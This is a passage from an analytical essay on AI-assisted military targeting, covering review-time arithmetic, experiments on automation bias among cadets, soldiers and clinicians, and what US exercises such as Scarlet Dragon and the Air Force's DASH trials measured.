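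The current American project is Next Generation Command and Control, a combination of software, shared data and radios that lets every level from the individual soldier to the corps use AI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). In it, Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, says that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest "wins". In July 2026 the Army said it would extend the system beyond the two divisions that had tested it, although DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some parts might not go forward. A more basic difficulty is that many units aren't structured to work with data in this way, according to Myers (2026) in *The Army wants its units to use more data*. A company would also need analysts, who are harder to provide than the data.

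### What a small unit lacks

An infantry company has a commander, a few lieutenants and perhaps a skilled drone pilot, but it doesn't normally have a lawyer, a specialist in civilian harm or a second intelligence analyst.

The missing lawyer matters little when a tank is firing at the company, because soldiers learn the rules of engagement for such cases in advance. It matters much more when a truck seems to carry both ammunition and wounded men, or when a military radio is operating from the roof of an occupied building. A civilian-harm specialist would know how far fragments travel from a particular bomb and how many people are likely to be at home at that hour. If the local unit has been in the area long enough, it may know better than the specialist how many people are likely to be home.

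The absence of a second analyst may be the most serious problem. In a small unit, the person who found the target may also be the one who reviews it. Suppose one person misses half of the wrong targets. If a second person checks independently and also misses half, a quarter get past both. Removing the second person would double the number of wrong targets that get through, even if the first works just as carefully.

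Local units also see only part of the picture. A unit's drone may show a truck in the next valley, but not that a neighbouring unit's scouts are hiding beside the road, or that the truck belongs to an aid organisation that gave headquarters its route. A shared map could supply both facts while the link works, though it could also introduce the double counting described above. A unit can store a copy of the no-strike list on its own computers, but the copy starts to go out of date when the connection drops. One precaution would be a rule that a unit without a link may fire at vehicles and troops that threaten it but must wait before striking a building, unless somebody is shooting from it. Waiting would usually sacrifice little, because most buildings will still be there when the link returns.

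Soldiers have always made lethal decisions without a lawyer beside them, but those decisions now reach further. Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, observes that a 20-year-old corporal can now call in the kind of air strikes a 40-year-old colonel used to direct. Drones and long-range weapons let a small unit strike places none of its members has ever visited. The argument from local knowledge doesn't apply to those places, because the unit, like headquarters, knows them only from a screen.

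These objections compare small units with a well-staffed headquarters, which may not exist. Common Dreams, a left-leaning American news site, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has overseen the dismantling of efforts to limit civilian harm in war. If the specialist's post at headquarters is empty, moving the decision to a small unit loses no specialist input.

### The general on the video feed

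Some writers expect networks to centralise decisions instead. A network that gives junior soldiers more information also lets generals see what those soldiers see, and the generals may start giving them orders. Defense One (2017) argues that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised and direct control. In the 19th century, generals in the Prussian army, which invented mission command, were already complaining about constant telegrams from headquarters.

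Singer collected modern cases of generals making tactical decisions. A four-star general told him proudly that he had spent two hours watching drone video of a compound, then ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. Four different generals told a battalion commander in Iraq where to put his units during one battle. A brigadier general told a special forces captain, four levels below him, where to place individual soldiers. According to Singer, the network enthusiasts around Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had expected decisions to move down the ranks instead.

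Other evidence, mostly testimony, supports this. *Decentralized Decision Making*, an article for US Marines, argues that nearly two decades of counterinsurgency with perfect communications moved decisions levels above where they belong. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said in Breaking Defense (2017) that in practice the Army specified everything a subordinate had to do. A new manual may not fix this, since War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, suggests that no doctrine can solve lack of trust and aversion to risk. The rule that commanders stay responsible for delegated decisions probably adds to the centralisation, because a general who will have to answer for a bad strike has a strong reason to watch it.

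Intervention from above can be useful. Singer accepts that nobody knows a commander's intent better than the commander. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, calls the fear of micromanagement exaggerated. It argues that this fear kept successful tactics from spreading in Iraq, because senior officers were reluctant to impose them on brigade commanders.

The general's attention is a limited check, though, because he is often looking at the same picture as everyone else. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watching live video mistook al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. In the invasion of Iraq the next year, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near some of his troops on a digital map and concluded that those troops were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of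 the invasion, against groups too small for the map to show. Even the general who watched for two hours mostly established that armed men were using the compound. He reasoned that any civilians inside must have known this, but that didn't help him judge how many there were. Central control can also be slow without being careful. An Air Force officer told Singer about information that could have saved lives and "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

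Most of these stories come from officers with a grievance, and from wars when few targets came up at a time and nobody seriously jammed the links. The general's method could not work in a larger war. Viewing 1,000 targets a day (an illustrative figure) for two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or 167 generals on 12-hour shifts, so someone more junior or software would have to decide.

Central control could persist in a less visible form. Suppose headquarters sets the score above which a detection appears as a "launcher" on every unit's screen. If it lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, every unit has more detections to judge. The units still decide on each strike, but headquarters determines which detections they spend time judging.

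### The arithmetic of less time

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time they have to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen without anybody choosing to check less. All the numbers are illustrative. The daily totals of 1,000 and 5,000 match Manson's figures for what Maven can process, but are used here only to set the scale.

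Take a decision cycle of 60 minutes, in which people spend 10 minutes judging the target. The other 50 go on searching for data, copying it between systems, waiting and passing messages. If software makes all of that 100 times faster, the cycle takes:

**10 + 50/100 = 10.5 minutes**

The cycle is now almost six times as fast, and judgement has lost nothing. But judgement makes up 95% of what remains. Making the routine work faster still, even instant, would save only another 30 seconds. A commander who wants a five-minute cycle has to cut judgement from 10 minutes to 4.5. (Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Once a program's fast parts are fast enough, only the slow part matters.)

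Real cycles also include the flight of an aircraft or missile, and staff can use that time to check the target. If a bomber needs 12 minutes to arrive, they can spend 10 of them judging the target and call the bomber off if they find a problem, so the judgement adds no delay. However, refusing a strike may be harder once the aircraft is overhead, and staff cannot call it off if the link to it fails.

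Reviewers run short of time because of the number of targets, not the speed of the cycle alone. A staff with six targets a day can spend an hour or more on each, if the targets stay put. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have 14,400 minutes between them, which allows 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and 2.9 minutes for 5,000. This assumes that nobody takes a break, that targets arrive evenly and that one person reviews each. If two people have to agree, the times fall to 7.2 and 1.4 minutes. With one person per target, keeping the 14.4 minutes at 5,000 targets would take 100 reviewers.

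Decentralisation changes this calculation because reviewers can no longer share the work. Suppose the army sends one reviewer to each of 20 units. The total review time stays the same, but if one unit is in heavy fighting and produces 200 of the day's 1,000 targets, its reviewer has 3.6 minutes for each, while the other 19 reviewers average about 17. Delegation does add review time if it brings in people who were not reviewing targets before, such as company commanders, but they must also run the battle.

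The number of errors that survive review depends on three things:

**surviving errors = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers miss**

If 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 75% of the errors, they miss 5 of the 20 errors in 1,000 proposals. If the number of proposals rises to 5,000 and hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors, they miss 50 of 100. The table shows the effect of each change separately, and the catch rate that would keep the number of missed errors at 5.

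| Proposals a day (illustrative) | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 75% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 95% | 5 |

Five times as many proposals give five times as many surviving errors if nothing else changes, so this part of the tenfold increase does not depend on reviewers being tired or credulous. The further doubling depends on whether people catch a smaller share of errors in 2.9 minutes than in 14.4, which experiments can test.

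The 5,000 proposals include 4,900 correct ones, up from 980, so the number of errors for each correct target has only doubled. A defender of the faster system could argue that this ratio is a fairer measure than the total number of errors. That is reasonable if the additional targets were worth striking, but it doesn't reduce the danger to people in the 45 additional places that the army may now attack by mistake. Better software could reduce it. With the catch rate at 50%, errors would return to 5 a day if the software cut the share of wrong proposals tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%.

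The same formula shows how much local knowledge must reduce errors to make up for weaker checking. Suppose headquarters receives 1,000 proposals, of which 2% are wrong, and catches 75% of the errors because it has a second analyst. Of the 20 errors, 5 survive. Local units without a second analyst catch only half, so they do as well as headquarters if knowing the ground halves the share of wrong proposals to 1%, since 10 errors then enter and 5 survive. In this example, decentralisation leads to more deaths if local knowledge reduces errors by less than half, and fewer if it reduces them by more. The size of this reduction is probably the most useful thing to measure in the argument about delegation, and the doctrine manuals give no figure for it.

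The catch rate also depends on more than how much time a reviewer has. A reviewer who studies an outdated record for an hour still has only outdated information, while a three-minute call to somebody near the building might settle the matter. Tests of the AI model alone can't measure the catch rate. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that such tests reveal little about how people use AI under stress, in a hierarchy and short of time.

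### When machines give people time back

The best reply to this arithmetic is that reviewers did not have the full 14 minutes per target to think, because they also had to copy coordinates. Cukor's estimate that only 3% of the work was analysis suggests that software could free a lot of time for thought. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), the retired general Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information would presumably have counted against a strike.

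The illustrative numbers support this reply. If the staff doubled their time for judgement from 10 minutes to 20, the cycle would still take only 20.5 minutes, about a third of the original hour, so they would be both faster and more careful.

Whether they stay more careful depends on how many targets they take on. Suppose the same 20 people did all the work in the old 60-minute cycle, both routine and judgement. They could handle 240 targets in a 12-hour day. Software then cuts the routine work to half a minute per target. If commanders keep the number of targets at 240, people have almost an hour to judge each one. At 1,000 targets, they have 13.9 minutes for each, still more than the original 10. The break-even point is about 1,370 targets, or 5.7 times the old number. If commanders raise the number to 5,000, people have only 2.4 minutes to judge each target.

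The calculation also assumes that the army keeps all 20 people. If the army moves ten of them elsewhere because of the software, the break-even point falls by half.

There is reason to expect commanders to use the time saved to increase speed and volume. If winning depends on being faster than the enemy, as Driscoll believes, no cycle time stays fast enough for long. Once both sides have automated the routine work, human judgement is the only large part of the cycle left to shorten. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace people with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. This is an American officer's opinion of his country's adversaries, but the belief alone can create pressure to decide faster.

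The pressure varies by target, however. A missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes and an artillery battery may be about to fire, but a warehouse will stay where it is. Spending an extra half-hour on the warehouse makes almost no difference to the battle, and old records do the most harm when the target is a fixed building. The reply is therefore most convincing for planned strikes on fixed sites, provided that staff use the time to get a new picture or make a telephone call rather than look at the same screen for longer.

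Some of the time saved has little to do with judgement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a US general who credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may make the crew detour or abandon the mission, but a late one may get them killed, so it makes sense to send warnings quickly with little checking. When civilians may be present, a mistaken strike is worse than a late one, so it makes sense to check more before striking.

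Official statements are often too vague to show which kind of time an army has saved. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions. Both claims can be true whether or not the time saved came from checking. The person who decides loses nothing if the processes consisted of moving data between systems, but has less to base the same decision on if they included comparing an old target folder with recent pictures. Manson thinks something like the second case is happening, and told GZERO Media that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

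The outcome also depends on what happens to proposals that nobody has had time to judge. If twenty reviewers insist on spending 14.4 minutes on each proposal, they will get through 1,000 of the day's 5,000, leave 5 errors and have 4,000 proposals waiting in the evening. If they clear the whole list, they may leave 50 errors. The commander will see the backlog the same night but may not find out about the additional errors for months.

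## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The arithmetic above depends on the share of wrong proposals that a hurried reviewer catches, which is unknown. Psychologists have measured something close to it since the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people fly with automated help. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, volunteers monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Those who also had a computer aid that was usually right did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, quote Mosier and Skitka's explanation that people check the aid instead of the instruments, using automated output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking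 and processing".

Researchers later looked for the same errors in medicine. According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, earlier studies found that clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases. A pooled analysis found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. (If that is a relative increase, an error rate of 20% would become about 25%.)

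Military cases suggest that people can trust machines too much or too little. The Minab school strike in 2026 was followed by reports of over-reliance on software, whereas in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct data about an airliner. The results of the military experiments also conflict, though differences in what participants could see for themselves explain some of the conflict.

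### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. People who have used a few AI tools may trust them before learning where they fail.

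The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall. The published coefficients give 16% only for a background score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the same curve gives about 19%. So people who know a lot about AI may be no less willing to change their answers than people who know nothing about it.

Some of the changed answers were corrections, because Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right. They found that a moderate background makes people more willing to take AI advice, whether right or wrong.

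Skill at the task mattered about as much. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. An army that wants fewer careless approvals might therefore gain as much from teaching officers to recognise vehicles as from teaching them about AI.

### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The paper compares them with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

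Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures, with no time limit, and were told after each one whether they were right. They then saw ten more pictures, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Five were easier, with some features partly hidden, and five were harder, with one feature completely hidden.

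After giving their first answer, participants saw a recommendation of "friendly" or "enemy". It came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The screen then reminded participants of their first answer and let them keep or change it. In a few rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

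Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, because participants in the harder rounds could not check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which participants switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
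| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The adjusted percentages are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds with correct advice, about half of the total, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjustment also controls for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, but this seems to make little difference. Without these controls, dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8%. The adjusted figures are more useful for oversight because they measure how often people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

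Even these figures understate how often wrong advice would survive a review. When a cadet's first answer is already wrong, wrong advice matches it and the cadet has no reason to change the answer. If first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice would survive in about 23% + 8% = 31% of cases among cadets and 48% + 18% = 66% among civilians. On this rough estimate, the cadets would catch 69% of the machine's errors, close to the illustrative 75% used earlier. They would miss most of the rest because they had misidentified the aircraft themselves, not because of automation bias.

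Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. These percentages are probably far too high. For the cadets, 44.4% is 229 of the 516 rounds, but the advice was correct in only about 258. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, although they had got 77% right in practice. The count seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times, so there can't have been many more rejections than that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure can't separate distrust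 of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice looks more reliable, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training is a likely explanation but say they can't prove it. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. In their model, background in AI did not predict errors, and the cadets' average background score of about 0.4 would put them near the peak of the curve fitted to the nine-country survey, where people are most willing to switch. The two groups were also tested three years apart, and the public was exposed to chatbots in between. Another possibility is that the cadets tried harder. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, which suggests that many of them didn't understand the task or didn't care.

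Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had made the description unrelated to whether the advice was right.

The experiment was easier than reviewing real targets in several ways. The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, they reviewed ten pictures rather than working a night shift, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also formed their own view before they saw the advice, which is itself a safeguard, whereas an officer looking at Maven may see the yellow box first. The design could not measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to notice something the machine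 had not flagged.

The error rate was also unrealistic. About half of the advice was wrong, compared with 2% of the proposals in the illustrative list. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software would produce fewer wrong proposals but might also make reviewers worse at catching the rest.

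### Soldiers who prefer human intelligence

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a more realistic setting. They built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

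*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes experimental research in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume it without evidence.

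This evidence is important because the participants were military and the decision was about a strike. But the study compares trust in software with trust in people, who can also be wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of the proposed strikes were justified, and soldiers approved 80% of the analysts' proposals and 70% of the software's. They would look averse to the software while still approving too many of its proposals. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. Soldiers who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would over the hundredth target in a night of real operations.

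In an experiment described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated information made no detectable difference to people's decisions, for better or worse, so the experiment found neither bias nor aversion. The researchers attribute this to participants being confident enough in what they could perceive directly. They add that it would be too hasty to expect the same result on a real battlefield.

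Surveys of serving personnel record what they say they would trust, which may differ from what they do. In Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), American service members judged imaginary AI-enhanced weapons that differed in nine attributes. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets the researcher estimate how much each attribute affects the judgements. Trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Overall, the respondents doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent.

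*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports another conjoint experiment, from October 2023, with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It concerned AI for strategic decisions, which usually allow more time than a strike on a moving truck. Kahn and colleagues read Lushenko's work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. Officers can sincerely support oversight in a questionnaire and still accept a machine's advice too quickly in the middle of the night.

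### When people can't check for themselves

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference than the military studies did. In two experiments, participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds.

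The robot's advice was random. Participants did not know this, but the researchers had told them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong, according to UC Merced, where Holbrook works. UC Merced's *Study* reports that their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices only about 50%, the score expected from always following random advice. The participants had seen pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike beforehand, and interviews suggested that they took the decisions seriously.

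Financial stakes don't seem to prevent over-reliance on AI advice. In a non-military experiment with real payments, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (*Trust and reliance on AI*, 2024) found that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment. They and others often lost money as a result.

These results may differ from the Australian one because of what people could see. The Australian participants trusted their own perception and ignored the AI. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture, and the robot's advice seemed better than that. The cadets fall in between, since they could compare the aircraft with a guide but had only a few seconds. This is a hypothesis, because the studies differ in many other ways, but it fits most of them.

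It would also mean that one officer could, on the same shift, doubt a wrong label on a sharp picture but defer to a stale record or a wrong match, much as Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot.

### Whether less time makes it worse

The aircraft experiments had time limits, but they can't isolate the effect of time pressure because the time limit and the picture changed together. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which could be due to the shorter time, the hidden feature or both. Defense One's account of the West Point study mentions that the pressures of battle might make soldiers more inclined to trust faulty advice, but the cadets were not under that kind of pressure.

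Rosbach and colleagues isolated the effect of time pressure in a pathology experiment. They asked 28 practitioners, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with the help of an AI. In both sessions, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working detector, so its bad advice resembled what such software really produces. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

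On average, the AI reduced the error in people's estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To count automation bias, the researchers used a medical threshold. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of 25% could lead to a wrong treatment. In 29 of the 560 assisted judgements, the AI moved a person from the wrong side to the right one. In 38, or about 7%, a person who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. The AI thus improved the average estimate while causing slightly more errors than it corrected at the point where the decision changes. (Some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't give the same estimate twice.)

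The countdown did not change how often this happened, which was in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without it. But the estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without. Average reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), a statistically significant difference.

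With so few cases, the equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure does not affect how often such cases occur. Even if all 560 judgements were independent, chance could hide a true difference of about four percentage points, and a rise from 7% to 11% would matter a great deal over thousands of targets. The finding of larger errors rests on the same 38 cases. The increase in reliance is the best-supported finding because it draws on nearly all the judgements.

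Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they depended on it less. They also cite an experiment on predicting students' grades, in which time limits made it harder for people to move away from the AI's suggestion. The results may conflict because reading and weighing advice also takes time. Hurried people may skip the advice when they can do the task at a glance, but use it to save time when the task requires long and careful work.

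The results may apply best to numerical estimates in targeting, such as how many people are in a building. An officer who estimates about twenty people and then sees a software estimate of two might settle on eleven, and might be more likely to do so when rushed.

None of these experiments tests a cut from 14.4 minutes per target to 2.9, the change calculated earlier. Their participants lose a few seconds of looking at one picture. A targeting officer who has three minutes can still look at the picture, but probably can't telephone a unit near the building or wait for a drone to send a new image. If so, haste would do harm mostly by preventing such checks, and an experiment that puts all the evidence on the screen would not measure that harm.

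Rosbach and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own study. Pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down. Targeting staff are in the same position. An experiment that gave officers either 50 or 250 proposals in shifts of equal length, with the same proportion of errors, would be much more informative.

### Training, first judgements and better displays

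Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make even obvious errors. They recommend training, better design and better procedures, but there is little evidence that any particular remedy works on targeting staff.

The gap between cadets (8.3%) and civilians (18.2%) suggests that training may matter, but people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so the gap does not measure the effect of a course. The nine-country survey is a reason to be cautious about very short courses. If its curve reflects cause and effect, teaching a little about AI to people who know nothing about it would make them about five percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice.

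Professional experience may help more. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, or by 0.18 between people with less than 5 years and those with more than 15. Less reliance is an improvement only when the advice is bad.

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is plausible because people who have already looked at the evidence have something to compare the advice with. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. But the West Point experiment required a first answer from everyone, so it can't show how much the requirement helped. Holbrook's participants also gave a first answer, and many then abandoned it for random advice. Making a judgement first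 probably protects people from bad advice only if they have good enough evidence to defend that judgement.

Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli study, more detail removed the gap between trust in software and trust in analysts, and according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. That would help if the software was right, but if it was wrong, the same detail might have persuaded soldiers to approve a bad strike. The pathologists could see which cells the AI had detected, along with examples meant to explain its reasoning, yet their estimates still moved towards the AI's, even when it was inaccurate. They gave bad advice less weight than good advice, however. Romeo and Conti also warn in their review that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

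A display could also state how reliable the system is. The closest the experiments came to testing this was describing the adviser as either well tested or still in testing. The description changed the cadets' rate of switching by 3.9 percentage points and, after AI advice, changed the full nine-country sample's rate by about 1.7 points. These are small effects from one sentence of text. A numerical score might have a larger effect, but neither experiment tried one, and a score like the Air Force program's 90% would make matters worse if people believed it.

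Armies could find out much of this themselves. During an exercise, organisers could mix known errors into the list of proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. With 140 planted errors and a catch rate of 75%, the result would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, enough to tell 75% from 50%. Repeating the exercise with more proposals per reviewer would show how the extra volume affects the catch rate. The planted errors should include old records and wrong matches as well as mislabelled vehicles.

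Requiring a first judgement might also take less time than it seems. If reviewers looked at each picture for ten seconds before the software's label appeared, doing so for 5,000 proposals would take about 14 hours in total, or 42 minutes for each of 20 reviewers in a 12-hour shift. A first judgement would help only with errors that are visible in the picture.

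## Military exercises and trials: what was timed and what was not

Military exercises would suit the planted-error test because the organisers usually know where every target is and could easily mark the answers. But the organisers mostly publish how fast people worked and how many targets or plans they produced.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven for its artillery. Soldiers practise most of the decision cycle: finding possible targets, working out which ones they may lawfully strike, ranking them, assigning them to firing units and shooting. They start with simple simulations and end with live rounds against dummy targets.

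Probasco, whose team interviewed participants and watched a development exercise in June 2023, reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity, but it is quoting Probasco, so there is still only one observation.

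Neither account defines "performance". If it means targets handled per day, a cell that let through twice as many wrong targets would still have matched the old one. The head counts may not be comparable either. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, and the figure of 20 for the exercises probably leaves out the software companies' engineers, who worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and collected complaints. Still, even a tenfold saving in staff would be very large. Much of the saving probably came from work that needed little judgement, because without Maven soldiers collected the data, asked for permission and matched the munitions by hand.

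According to Probasco, operators in the exercises also overruled the software, switching off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. They were well placed to do so because developers were nearby and wanted to hear about faults, and there was no threat of enemy fire.

Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it. If 20 people shared that work, each decision would get 72 seconds. The corps's targeting team processed only 55 targets a day when it supported a real operation, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials told the auditors that advanced AI tools could raise that to 5,000 a day.

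### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

Project Convergence is the US Army's effort to connect its sensors with its weapons. After the first large exercise, in the Arizona desert in 2020, Army officials said they had cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

The clock must have stopped before anything hit the target, since an artillery shell takes roughly a minute to fly 20 kilometres. The 20 seconds therefore covered handling the data and choosing a weapon. The older 20 minutes presumably included people reading out coordinates over the radio and typing them into another computer, and removing those steps takes away no human judgement. Someone may also have vetted the targets before the clock started. But any judgement that remained within the 20 seconds had to be very quick. By comparison, the West Point cadets had up to 10 seconds just to decide whose aircraft was in a picture.

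### The Air Force's race between people and software

The US Air Force has published some figures on errors as well as times from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In a typical sprint, software companies and an in-house Air Force team spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one step of planning, and military crews solve problems with and without the tools. The first sprint took place in April 2025. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* quotes the official verdict that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality". The Air Force published figures for later sprints. In May 2026 it also ran a larger version, MASH, which joined three steps together.

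| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 | MASH, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Write a full plan of action | Three planning steps in a row |
| People alone | 3 plans in 16 minutes | About 19 minutes | One tasking in 50–60 minutes |
| With software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute | Five or six taskings in the same time |
| Usable plans, people alone | "On par" with the software | 48% | No figure given |
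| Usable plans, software | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool | No figure given |

The times for DASH-2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. The machine's eight seconds don't include the time someone needs to find that mistake. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten plans, the job would take a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 for people working without the machine.

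The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. Henley writes for the Air Force wing whose squadron hosts the trials, and reports that the software was as accurate as people. This and Claude's remark can both be true if people's plans had faults too. Henley adds that 70% of the software's recommendations were valid and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share to more than 90%, but the higher figure is not a trial result.

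Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 12 seconds on each solution would need an hour to read those for one problem. A commander needs only one good plan and perhaps a couple of alternatives, so nobody has to read all 300. But then the software has to choose which few the officer reads, and the officer may miss a better plan further down the list.

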